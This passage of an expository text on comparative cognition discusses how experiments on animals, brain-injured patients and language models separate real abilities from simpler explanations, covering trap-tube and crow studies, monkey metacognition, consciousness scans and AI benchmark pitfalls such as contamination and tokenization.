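A poorly designed task has also made apes seem less capable than they are. In the trap-tube problem, an animal uses a tool to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a hole. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, report that apes learned much faster once they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. They also passed a control in which the experimenter turned the tube upside down, so the trap no longer mattered. An ape that had only learned to keep food away from the trap should have kept avoiding it.

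### New materials, and Povinelli's objection

In a *transfer test*, the problem stays the same but the materials are new. Success rules out the explanation that the animal has only memorised which objects earn food. Bastos and Taylor describe pigeons that learned to choose pictures of one, two and three shapes in ascending order. The pigeons could then order pictures of up to nine shapes without training on any number above three.

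Animals that correctly order numbers they have never seen can't have memorised the order, but they may have judged by area instead of number. Nine shapes usually cover more of a picture than four do, so an experimenter also has to vary the size of the shapes. If an animal gets food for correct answers, it soon begins to learn the new materials, so only its first few choices test transfer. A study of newly hatched ducklings avoided this problem by relying on imprinting instead of food. Ducklings that had imprinted on two identical objects later preferred a new pair of identical objects to a pair that differed.

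Daniel Povinelli extends the logical problem about mindreading to all *higher-order reasoning*, his term for reasoning about things an animal can't perceive, such as forces and other minds. In any new variant of a task, a rule about perceptible features, such as how heavy a stone feels, could also produce the right answer, so we never have to appeal to higher-order reasoning to explain it.

As with mindreading, evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. Each time an animal solves an unfamiliar variant at the first attempt, there are fewer rules it could plausibly have had already. Still, Povinelli has identified a real weakness in experiments that only record successes, because both explanations may predict every success. It is more useful to test a situation where only one explanation predicts a mistake.

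### Which mistakes should a crow make?

*Signature testing* looks for such mistakes. Neilands and colleagues used it on a problem that New Caledonian crows appear to solve by insight. The crows first learn to get food by pushing a small platform with their beaks until it collapses. When a tube then puts the platform out of reach, some crows drop stones down the tube without any training. They may understand that the platform needs force, which a heavy falling object provides, or they may have learned only that something has to touch the platform. Both explanations predict stone-dropping, but only a crow that understands force should care how heavy the object is.

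The team caught twelve wild crows and let each push the platform 30 times. They then fitted the tube and laid out ten blocks of the same size, in two colours. Five blocks weighed 15 grams, enough to collapse the platform, and five weighed 1 gram, too little to collapse it. The crows had already handled both kinds and, as a group, preferred neither.

Only two crows dropped a block. One dropped 12 heavy blocks and 22 light ones over ten trials. The other dropped a single light block, got no food and never dropped another. The experimenters then taught the eleven birds that had not completed the test to drop a stone. After ten successes with the stone, these birds faced the blocks again and picked up a heavy one first in 125 of 140 trials.

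Without that last step, the result would have meant little, because the crows might have been unable to tell the blocks apart or to resist the light ones. The trained birds could do both, but they may not have understood force. They may have looked for whatever felt most like the stone that had worked.

The two crows that invented stone-dropping were both juveniles, and one of them did it only once. Neilands and colleagues conclude that crows *can* invent stone-dropping without attending to weight, but not that crows never understand force. An adult with more experience might have chosen the heavy blocks.

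Three mechanisms remain possible. A crow may push a block into the tube to extend its reach, then let go when the block turns out to be too short. It may have learned that contact between its beak and the platform goes with food, and extended this to contact by other objects. Or it may understand that contact *causes* the platform to collapse. Neilands and colleagues cite some evidence against the third mechanism, a study suggesting that these crows don't work out how to produce an effect they have only observed. Offering a long stick and a short block could help test the first, because a crow that wants a longer reach should prefer the stick, even if the stick is too light to collapse the platform.

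Signatures can also support the richer explanation. Suppose an animal wants a token it can exchange for food, and an experimenter draws one token from each of two jars without showing them to the animal.

| | Good tokens | Worthless tokens | Chance of a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar A | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Jar B | 10 | 10 | 50% |

An animal that compares proportions should prefer the token from jar A, while one that just avoids the jar with more worthless tokens should prefer the token from jar B. Bastos and Taylor report that in tests of this kind, capuchin monkeys appear to use the simpler avoidance rule, while great apes and keas (New Zealand parrots) compare proportions.

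Like any other test, a signature test can mislead if two mechanisms produce the same mistake.

### Do the tasks measure what they are meant to measure?

Success at several different tasks counts against explanations based on a single cue, as in research on apes' understanding of what others see. But this works only if the tasks measure the same ability, and researchers often haven't checked. Tecwyn, in *Doing Reliable Research in Comparative Psychology*, gives the example of detour tasks, which researchers use to measure self-control. In these tasks, an animal has to go round a barrier instead of straight at the food. Pheasants that did well on one detour task did not consistently do well on another. Capuchins' and children's scores on a manual version were unrelated to their scores on a computer version.

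Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, explain two standards that psychologists apply to tests for people but rarely to tests for animals. A test is *reliable* if the same individuals get similar scores when they retake it. It has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. North Island robins, for example, turned out to prefer blue. If the food in a memory test were always under a blue lid, the robins would score well every time, whether or not they remembered where the food was.

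The evidence on reliability is fairly encouraging. When researchers retested chimpanzees on 13 tasks after two years, performance was stable overall, although it improved on four tasks and declined on one. An analysis of 25 species also found that individual differences were repeatable on the same task and across different tasks meant to measure the same ability. Tamarins were less consistent from one session to the next. Marmosets did worse on a very easy memory test after a long series of harder ones, probably because they had lost interest rather than the ability to remember.

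Scores on different tasks can also correlate when the tasks have no cognitive ability in common. Schubiger and colleagues cite a comparison in which bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on problems about the physical world. If bold animals do well on every such task, boldness alone will produce a correlation. Researchers therefore need to measure attention and boldness separately.

Small samples make all of this harder. Tecwyn cites a survey of 63 papers on how animals understand the physical world, in which the median experiment had seven subjects. Suppose seven animals each make one choice between two boxes. The probability that at least six choose correctly by luck is

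$$\frac{7+1}{2^7}=\frac{8}{128}\approx 0.06$$

If seven animals each choose once between two options, at least six will choose correctly by chance about 6% of the time. This just misses the usual 5% threshold, so only a perfect score would pass. If each animal had an 80% chance of choosing correctly, all seven would do so only about 21% of the time ($0.8^7$), and the experiment would usually miss their ability. Researchers try to compensate by giving each animal many trials, which shows more about those seven animals but not much more about their species.

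Because subjects are scarce, the same animals often take part in one experiment after another. In one study, rooks dropped stones into a tube of water to raise the level and reach floating food. But they had learned to drop stones in an earlier experiment, so they may have been repeating that behaviour. Comparisons between species have a related problem because few research groups can test more than one species, so two species often differ in their housing, experimenters and past tests as well as in their minds.

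Tecwyn also describes a bias in how researchers treat results. They credit a species with an ability if it passes a test, but if it fails, they usually look for faults in the task and seldom count the failure against their hypothesis. That caution is sometimes right, as the half-turned beam shows. But if no failure can count against a hypothesis, successes are weaker evidence for it. Researchers could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which failures would count, and by first showing that the animals can manage an easier version of the same task.

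### Writing the explanation as a model

Computational models make it harder to adjust an explanation after the fact. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, cite a survey in which 75 of 319 animal behaviour researchers (about 24%) said they used such models. In one of their examples, scrub-jays often move their hidden food if another bird watched them hide it. The jay may realise that the onlooker knows where the food is, or it may have learned to associate onlookers with theft. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues suggested a third possibility, that onlookers cause stress and stress makes jays hide food more often. They programmed a simulated jay to work this way, and its behaviour matched that of real jays in the laboratory.

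In words, all three explanations say that jays move food after being watched. A model has to specify how much, and after what experience. Take a simple version of the associative explanation, in which *V* is how strongly a jay links onlookers with theft. Each theft of its food changes *V* by

$$V_{\text{new}}=V_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(1-V_{\text{old}})$$

where α is the speed of learning. If *V* starts at 0 and α is 0.3, *V* is 0.30 after one theft, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. A jay that has never lost food should not move it at all. On the stress explanation, a jay needs no experience of theft, and other sources of stress should have the same effect as an onlooker. If jays instead work out what an onlooker will do from what they would do themselves, it should matter whether they have ever been thieves.

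Bastos and Taylor report that jays move their food only if they have stolen from others, and that they need not have seen another bird steal. This counts against the associative stress model as written here. Someone could save it by adding that former thieves find onlookers more stressful, but they would have to write this into the model, where others could test it.

A model can fit behaviour closely without being the right explanation. Johanni Brea and colleagues built two models of memory in food-hiding birds, one that replays past events and one that doesn't, and both matched the birds' behaviour. Researchers can still use such models to design a better test, by running both on imaginary experiments until they find one where the predictions differ, then trying it on real birds. A model with many adjustable quantities can fit almost anything, so it should also predict results that nobody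 used to build it.

Models can also be compared with individual animals. Manuel Baum and colleagues studied cockatoos that had to remove a disc, then a bar, and then open a door to reach food. They fed each state of the box and each action of the bird into several learning algorithms, and checked which algorithm's progress most resembled the cockatoo's. They had to treat "remove the disc" as a single yes-or-no step, although the bird needed its beak and claws to do it. If a cockatoo was slow because the disc was hard to grip, researchers using such a model could mistake clumsiness for slow learning.

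| Design | Rivals it separates | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the situation | A fixed sequence and behaviour that adjusts to circumstances | The change adds an unrelated difficulty, or the repeated step has an unnoticed use |
| Transfer to new materials | Memory for particular objects and a more general rule | The new materials share an overlooked cue with the old ones |
| Signature testing | Mechanisms that predict different mistakes | Another mechanism produces the same mistake |
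| Several different tasks | A cue found in one task and a general ability | The tasks measure different things, or all reward boldness or attention |
| Computational models | Explanations that sound alike but predict different amounts or timing | Several models fit equally well, or the model omits what made the task hard |

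## Can a choice or a brain signal stand in for a report?

An animal can't say that it is unsure of an answer, but an experimenter can let it skip a question, check before answering, or bet on the answer it has just given. If it skips, checks or bets low mainly when it would have been wrong, it may be keeping track of how much it knows, which psychologists call *metacognition*.

Hampton, Engelberg and Brady (2020), in *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys*, explain why a monkey's choices might stand in for a verbal report. A person who can't recall an acquaintance's name at a party can admit it, but can also act on it by asking a friend or avoiding her. They treat a monkey's choice to take or decline a memory test as equivalent to saying "I remember" or "I forget". The comparison covers only what the monkey can do with its memory, not what remembering feels like to it.

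### Skipping, checking and betting

In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones got closer to 2,100. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom used it after low tones, but used it more and more as the tones approached 2,100. It also swam more slowly towards the paddles on those trials and wavered between them, as Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020) recount in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*

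A person who did this would probably say the tones were hard to tell apart. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the psychologist Robert Hampton (2009) lists three other explanations, along with experimental designs that could exclude them.

| Why the animal declines | Design that counts against this |
|---|---|
| It has learned that certain tones or pictures seldom bring food | New tones, pictures or tasks |
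| It has learned that its own hesitation goes with mistakes | A choice offered before the animal sees the test |
| Neither answer attracts it much, so the remaining option wins | A choice offered before or after the test, not alongside it |
| It detects that it is unsure or has forgotten | None, so the case for it rests on excluding the others |

All four explanations fit the dolphin. It may have learned by association to avoid tones just below 2,100 hertz, and a new set of tones between 2,200 and 3,100 hertz would have tested this. *Response competition*, the explanation in the third row, doesn't even require the animal to have learned when to decline.

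Hampton separates public from private grounds for confidence. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from your training and the child's age, and your friend could judge equally well. If someone asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. An animal that declines a trial because the tone belongs to a difficult range is using public information. Its choice would resemble a person's report of having forgotten only if it relied on private information.

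Tests of *information-seeking* need much less training. In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes and let chimpanzees, orangutans and children watch the hiding on only some trials. The subjects usually chose at once if they had watched, but otherwise they usually bent down and looked through the tubes first. Response competition could still explain this, because an ape that knows where the food is has a strong urge to grab it, while one that doesn't may look around. If so, better food should strengthen the urge and reduce the looking. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that apes instead made more unnecessary checks when the food was better, but warns that they may just enjoy looking at good food.

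Unnecessary checks help distinguish species. When experimenters made it harder to look for hidden food, apes and macaques mainly dropped the checks they didn't need, but capuchin monkeys looked less whether or not they had seen the food being hidden. Capuchins have also peered into transparent tubes, and into bent tubes where they could not have seen the food. Ten dogs that could check boxes through a small window rarely did so, but in a later study, other dogs often looked through a gap in a fence when they had not seen where the food went. Looking through the window may have been an unnatural way for dogs to get information.

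In *betting* tests, the animal answers a question and then bets on whether its answer was right. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed monkeys six pictures and then nine, one of which had been among the six. After touching the picture it recognised, a monkey chose between a risky icon, which gave a large reward only if the answer was right, and a safe icon, which always gave a small one. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers, before they had been told whether they were right, and they continued to do so when the tests changed from perception to memory. But they were also slower when they were wrong, so they could have learned to choose the safe icon after a slow answer. Subias and colleagues cite a later experiment in which monkeys did not rely on their reaction times unless the experimenters disrupted part of their frontal cortex.

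It would also be odd to disqualify a monkey's response because the monkey used its own slowness as a cue. A person may say "I wasn't sure" partly because she noticed herself hesitating, and her statement is still a report of uncertainty.

### Declining a test before seeing it

In an experiment published in 2001, Hampton let two rhesus monkeys choose whether to take a memory test before it began. A monkey saw a picture on a screen, which then disappeared. After a delay, the monkey could take the test and earn a favourite food by picking the same picture out of several, or decline and get a guaranteed food it liked less. On other trials it had to take the test. Hampton had lengthened the delays until the monkeys scored between chance and perfection, so that they would have forgotten the picture on some trials but not others.

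The compulsory tests are essential, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. On compulsory tests it will be right 70% of the time, because a quarter of its guesses succeed. If it declines at random, it will also score 70% on the tests it accepts. But if it declines half of the tests for which it has forgotten the picture, and no others, its score on accepted tests will be

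$$\frac{0.6+0.2\times0.25}{0.6+0.2}\approx0.81$$

A monkey that declined every time it had forgotten would score 100%. Crystal (2019) calls this gap between chosen and compulsory tests *accuracy divergence*.

Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on compulsory ones. They also declined more often after longer delays. When Hampton showed no picture at the start of a trial, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined the great majority of tests. One of the two monkeys met all of Hampton's criteria in every condition, and the other did so in all but one.

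Because the monkeys chose before seeing the test, neither hesitation over the pictures nor competition between the answers can explain the result. The pictures were new every day, so the monkeys had not learned to avoid difficult ones. Eaton and colleagues mention that the monkeys might have used a long delay as a cue to decline. That could explain the effect of delay but not the choices on trials without a picture. Hampton suggests that a monkey might recognise from its posture or level of arousal whether it has been paying attention. This explanation would also have to account for the trials without a picture, for instance by assuming that seeing a picture makes the monkey attentive.

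Later experiments extended the result. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to touch whichever of two images had appeared earlier in a list. They did better when more images had come between the two, declined more of the harder tests, and were again more accurate on tests they had chosen to take. In a study that Subias and colleagues describe, experimenters disrupted one monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and it still declined tests appropriately. Nothing on the screen could have prompted it to decline, although the experimenters would also need to rule out the pulse itself as a cue.

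### Being unsure and knowing that one is unsure

Even a perfect version of Hampton's experiment would leave open how the monkey decides whether to take the test. According to Beran (2019), Jérémie Jozefowiez, John Staddon and Daniel Cerutti reported in 2009 that a simple behavioural model could reproduce the data from the main tests of the time. A similar model could work for memory. Suppose declining the test is always equally attractive to an animal, while taking it becomes more attractive as the animal's memory gets stronger. The animal will accept when its memory is strong and decline when it is weak, so it will do better on the tests it accepts. It could do this without having any thought about its memory.

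Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, make a similar objection without relying on association. They argue that an animal declines because it estimates a high risk of getting no food. That estimate is a thought about the world, like the curiosity that leads the animal to look into a tube. The psychologist Josef Perner describes the general difficulty as the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey can be uncertain, and act that way, without being aware of its uncertainty.

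Some evidence suggests that monkeys do more than act on a weak memory. When experimenters temporarily deactivated certain frontal areas, monkeys got worse at betting on their memories but not at remembering. In another study, monkeys were more confident about high-contrast pictures, although they remembered them no better than low-contrast ones. Both results are hard to explain if monkeys' bets simply follow the strength of their memories. People misjudge their own memories in similar ways. But the monkeys' bets could still come from a separate process that estimates the chance of food.

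Subias and colleagues describe a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and that simple association can't fully explain their behaviour. This is compatible with Perner's objection, because many researchers now credit animals with only *procedural* metacognition, in which feelings such as uncertainty guide behaviour without any concept of knowledge or belief. In *El caso perdue*, Mejía-Rendón (2026) defends this view for chimpanzees that use tools to find out what they don't know, against both purely associative accounts and those that require thoughts about thoughts. *Submetacognition* (2026), a conference abstract, revisits Heyes's proposal that simpler processes can produce behaviour that looks like mindreading, and seeks a similar account of metacognition.

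Experimenters are now studying which kinds of memory monkeys can judge. Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, had six monkeys judge their memories either during the delay or when the test appeared. Some tasks favoured actively holding a picture in mind, and others favoured recognising it as familiar. The monkeys judged accurately at both times. There is thus little doubt in 2026 that some monkeys' choices follow the state of their own memory, but researchers still disagree about whether the monkeys know they are doing this.

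For some purposes a choice of this kind is as good as a report, and it can even be better. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* compares bets with explicit statements of confidence and finds an advantage for the bets. But when a person says "I've forgotten", we also learn that she thinks of herself as having forgotten, which the monkey's choice doesn't show.

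### Asking a patient to imagine tennis

Doctors face a related problem with some patients who have severe brain injuries. A patient in a *vegetative state* may open her eyes but shows no sign of awareness at the bedside. She may be unaware of everything around her, or she may understand what people say and be unable to move.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a traumatic brain injury. While a scanner tracked blood flow in her brain, they sometimes asked her to imagine playing tennis and sometimes to imagine walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that each request increased activity in a distinct set of regions, and that both patterns resembled those of healthy volunteers.

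A general reaction to hearing speech would have looked the same for both requests. A sceptic could still suggest that the word "tennis" automatically activates movement regions, even in someone who isn't imagining a game. Owen's team replied that an automatic response to a word should fade quickly, whereas this activity lasted about half a minute, until they told her to rest. Doctors now call this condition *cognitive motor dissociation*. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes it from cases where the brain processes language but shows no sign of following a command.

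In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues studied another patient, a man who could not communicate at the bedside. They asked him questions about his life and told him to imagine tennis for "yes" and moving through familiar places for "no". His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of six questions. Unlike following a command, these answers were reports in the full sense, even though he never moved, because he was using an agreed signal to say what he thought.

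### Why a negative scan proves little

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined records of 353 adults from six centres in several countries. All had undergone a standard bedside examination and had been asked to perform mental tasks during a brain scan, an electroencephalogram (EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp), or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) followed them on at least one of the brain measures.

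The 241 patients included some in a *minimally conscious state minus*, who may follow a moving object with their eyes but don't follow commands. These patients made up 53% of the 60 who passed and 38% of the 181 who didn't, or about 101 people. The other 140 or so had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, and about 28 of them passed, which is about one in five. *Can she hear me?* gives the recent figure as up to one in four patients with a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness, a newer name for the vegetative state.

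The study also included 112 patients who *could* follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. The scan or EEG detected command-following in only 43 of them (38%) and missed it in the other 69.

This matters when an unresponsive patient fails. Suppose the brain measures detect 38% of patients who can follow commands, and wrongly pass 5% of those who can't. The 5% is invented. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of

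$$\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{can follow commands})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{cannot})}=\frac{0.62}{0.95}\approx0.65$$

If a doctor starts with a 50% probability that the patient can follow commands, a failure lowers it only to about 40%. A pass is 7.6 times as likely in a patient who can follow commands as in one who can't (0.38/0.05), so it raises the probability to 88%.

The 38% may not apply exactly to people who can't respond visibly. Someone with a clear mind and a paralysed body might do better in the scanner than a confused patient who can squeeze a hand. But misses are common even in healthy people, whose pass rates ranged from 70% to 100% in small studies at these centres. Patients must remember an instruction and keep up the effort for minutes, though their alertness varies from hour to hour. The researchers also chose strict statistical thresholds to avoid false alarms, which makes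 misses more likely.

The passes also call for some caution, because scans and EEG agreed little more than chance would produce, and the proportion of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2% to 45% between centres. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness fluctuates, that the two methods measure somewhat different things, and that the centres recruited and tested patients differently. Some false alarms would also reduce the agreement, and a patient needed to pass only one measure to count. The figure of one in four is therefore uncertain for patients in general, but these doubts barely weaken the evidence from the man who answered questions about his own life.

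### Reasoning without usable language

Owen's patient apparently understood speech but couldn't produce it. By contrast, people with severe *aphasia*, in which brain damage impairs language itself, can be awake and able to act but barely able to use sentences. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who had lost most of his grammar, in both speech and understanding, but still passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other people's false beliefs.

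In 2005 Varley and colleagues studied arithmetic in three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. The men had severe difficulty with grammar, for example in sentences where only the word order shows who did what to whom. Yet they could still use structure in arithmetic. They could handle subtractions in which reversing the numbers changes the answer, and calculations in which brackets determine what to do first.

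These cases are strong evidence against the idea that people do this kind of reasoning by putting sentences together in their heads, but much weaker evidence about creatures that have never had a language. All these men learned to talk and calculate before their injuries, so language may have been necessary to acquire abilities that no longer depend on it. Davidson could also point out that the men had spent decades interpreting other people's speech. They also still had some words, which may have helped them understand what the experimenters wanted.

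### What a shared language changes

An experimenter can tell a patient which signal to give and what it will mean. Nobody had ever rewarded Owen's patient for activity in her brain's movement areas, so she can't have learned by trial and error to produce it on request. A monkey has to learn what the option to decline does by using it and seeing what food it gets. The same training could teach the monkey to respond to some cue instead, so experiments with animals need far more controls.

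The patient's brain activity is also easier to interpret because healthy volunteers have produced the same patterns and can confirm that they were imagining tennis. A monkey can't say what it was doing when its frontal cortex became active, and anyone who measures activity inside an AI model similarly lacks independent confirmation.

The starting odds also differ. The patient could think, remember and talk before her injury, and the doctor wants to know whether those abilities have survived. With a monkey, the question is whether its species has the ability at all. Equally strong results should therefore often leave us more confident about the patient than about the monkey.

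A test that relies on shared language can miss thought in people who have lost that language. A man with severe aphasia who also couldn't move might not understand a request to imagine tennis when he hears "yes". If he didn't, his scan would look like that of someone who had no thoughts. Tests designed for animals don't rely on language, so if he could move again, he might show that he knew he lacked information by bending down to look through a tube.

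## What can behavioural tests show about AI systems?

Anyone can test a language model by typing an instruction, whereas a monkey needs long training before it can take a memory test. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training turns them into assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers usually test them on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems, and report the percentage solved. This percentage doesn't show how the model got its answers, so testers face the same underdetermination as researchers who study animals.

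### Passing without the ability

Many benchmarks are on the internet, where developers also collect training text. A model may therefore have seen the questions and their answers, a problem known as *data contamination*. Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that this seems to happen rather often. A model that has never seen the exact question may still answer it by *approximate retrieval*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term for piecing an answer together from similar questions and answers.

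Some invented numbers show how much contamination matters. Suppose a model with the ability passes a test with probability 0.9. A model without it passes with probability 0.1, or 0.9 if it saw the answers in training. If *c* is the probability that the training data contained the answers, a pass has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9c+0.1(1-c)}$$

With an old public benchmark, *c* might be 0.5, which gives a ratio of only 1.8. If the testers wrote new questions and kept them secret, *c* might be 0.02, and the same pass would have a ratio of about 7.8. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends private questions and an independent check of both the tasks and the results.

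Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent *shortcuts*, which are accidental features of the questions that go with the right answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) describes a possible shortcut in a set of 18 story analogies. In one story, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to get some to find out, but can't reach them. In the correct match, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong match, she simply wants the records, finds that she can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The correct match has the same causes and effects as the mule's story, but it also has very similar sentences in the same order, so a model could choose it by comparing sentences.

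Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance, which seemed to reduce the accuracy of the models they tested more than that of people. They also found that in an earlier study, OpenAI's GPT-4 had chosen the correct story 16 times out of 18 when it came first but only 11 times when it came second. The order is irrelevant to the analogy and made no such difference to people.

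Image recognition is a more disputed case. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, compare image-recognition networks with Clever Hans. The networks can match people at naming objects in photographs, but fail when a picture is altered too slightly for people to notice. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mostly on superficial textures and patterns. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, is less sure. One network, for example, labels a slightly altered panda a gibbon, but such networks have to choose a label from a fixed list, whatever the picture. When people also had to choose from a list, they could often guess which labels networks had given to pictures that looked meaningless. Some of the features that networks use are invisible to people but also predict what is in ordinary photographs,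 unlike Clever Hans's cues, which worked only when the questioner knew the answer.

### Failing in spite of the ability

Before a language model reads text, a program splits it into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or groups of digits. The way it splits numbers can make arithmetic needlessly hard. If it cuts the numbers in 1234567 + 765432 into threes from the left, the model gets 123, 456, 7 and 765, 432, so the groups don't line up. Cutting from the right gives 1, 234, 567 and 765, 432, which do. Voudouris and colleagues cite a study in which this change alone greatly improved language models' arithmetic. Testers who had seen only the earlier scores might have concluded that the models couldn't add.

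The form of the question can also hide an ability, as Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed in 2024 with judgements of grammar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe the experiment. Hu and Frank used pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". One method was to show a model both sentences and ask it to reply with the number of the better one. The other used the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token. Adding up their logarithms gives a score for the whole sentence:

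$$\log P(\text{sentence})=\sum_i \log P(\text{token}_i\mid\text{earlier tokens})$$

A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "Every child" it gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" 0.0002, and that "studied" is equally likely after either. The correct sentence is then 100 times as probable. The same model might still choose the wrong sentence when asked which is grammatical, perhaps because it tends to pick whichever comes second. Hu and Frank found that models, especially small ones, often did better on the probability comparison than when asked directly.

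Because the sentences differ by one word, their length and topic can't explain the preference. But a model may assign "have" a low probability only because people seldom write it there. Its probabilities can show that it distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but not that it regards the second sentence as a mistake.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always reveals a missing ability. Having to answer a question about grammar was an extra demand, unrelated to telling good sentences from bad. Models can also fail because they don't get enough computation. Many recent models can reason by writing intermediate text before they answer, and users can turn this off. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting task in which six models were right 80.3% of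 the time without this reasoning and 99.3% with it. On one item, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was wrong all 100 times without reasoning and right all 100 times with it.

One process in a model can also interfere with another. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on addition in which numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock. A network had already formed a general method for these sums, but memorised answers interfered with it, and the network did well on new sums only after further training had removed them.

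Comparisons between people and machines can also be unfair because the two are tested under different conditions. In a 2022 study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples before the questions, they did as well as people or better. Buckner points to similar comparisons between children and chimpanzees, in which the child sits on a caregiver's lap and the chimpanzee faces a stranger of another species through Plexiglas.

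### Advice to testers

Mitchell draws six principles from the study of babies and animals:

| Principle | What a tester should do |
|---|---|
| Know your own bias | Don't assume that a fluent model has the abilities of a fluent person |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own | Think of other ways to produce the same answers, and run a control for each |
| Vary the problems | Change features that shouldn't matter, and see whether the score holds |
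| Be curious about mechanisms | Find out how the model gets its answers as well as how many are right |
| Separate performance from competence | Check whether something unrelated to the ability caused a failure or a success |
| Study failures | Sort the mistakes by type, and publish negative results |

Mitchell illustrates the first principle with a monkey that seems to be smiling happily but is terrified. The example for the last principle is a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent. We would expect this pattern from a system trained to predict text, and testers who looked only at the overall score would miss it. Mitchell thinks AI researchers especially neglect the second principle, partly because conferences in the field often dismiss attempts to repeat or extend earlier work as lacking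 novelty.

Voudouris and colleagues give similar advice but weigh the two kinds of error more equally. A tester should vary the input format and task structure to find out what causes a failure before concluding that a model lacks an ability, and should rule out other explanations for a success before concluding that it has one. These include explanations that someone testing people would not consider, such as the possibility that the model processes 999 as a single symbol.

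Millière and Rathkopf think that language model researchers already guard against crediting models with abilities they lack, but rarely against overlooking abilities they have. Besides auxiliary oversight, they describe *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't solve the problem as a person would. A model that has learned a general method of adding can add, even if no person uses that method, whereas one that has only memorised a table of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum outside the table. They therefore ask testers to find out how general a model's method is, if possible by looking inside the model.

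Knowing the method a model uses helps to predict where it will fail next, which is one reason for Mitchell's curiosity about mechanisms. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave mechanisms out and define abilities by what a system can accomplish. That seems workable if the test problems are varied enough, but no set of problems covers every situation in which people will use a model.

Buckner's term *anthropofabulation* refers to another unfair standard, in which critics compare machines with an idealised picture of human thought. In Buckner's view, for example, critics undercount a child's examples when they say that a child needs one and a network needs millions. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and its brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner suggests counting this as tens of thousands of examples.

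*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments that psychologists had designed for people. It compared the average answers of models and people using R², which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. On text experiments, the best models reached 0.59, while two halves of the human sample agreed with each other at 0.93. Newer models agreed more with people, but this agreement improved far more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding. The gap is good evidence that these models don't judge as people do. But many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer, so a model that differs from people on them isn't necessarily less able.

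### A rearranged alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy. One kind uses strings of letters. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. A model might reach this answer by reasoning, or it might depend on having seen the alphabet in its usual order many times.

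Changing the alphabet helps separate these explanations. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) sets out the logic for many tasks. When the usual conditions change, a model should do about as well if its method is general, and worse if its method depends on those conditions. Models of that time did worse on most of the paper's altered tasks, though usually better than chance.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried letter strings with a rearranged alphabet. Its first thirteen letters are enough for an example:

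x y l k w b f z t n j r q

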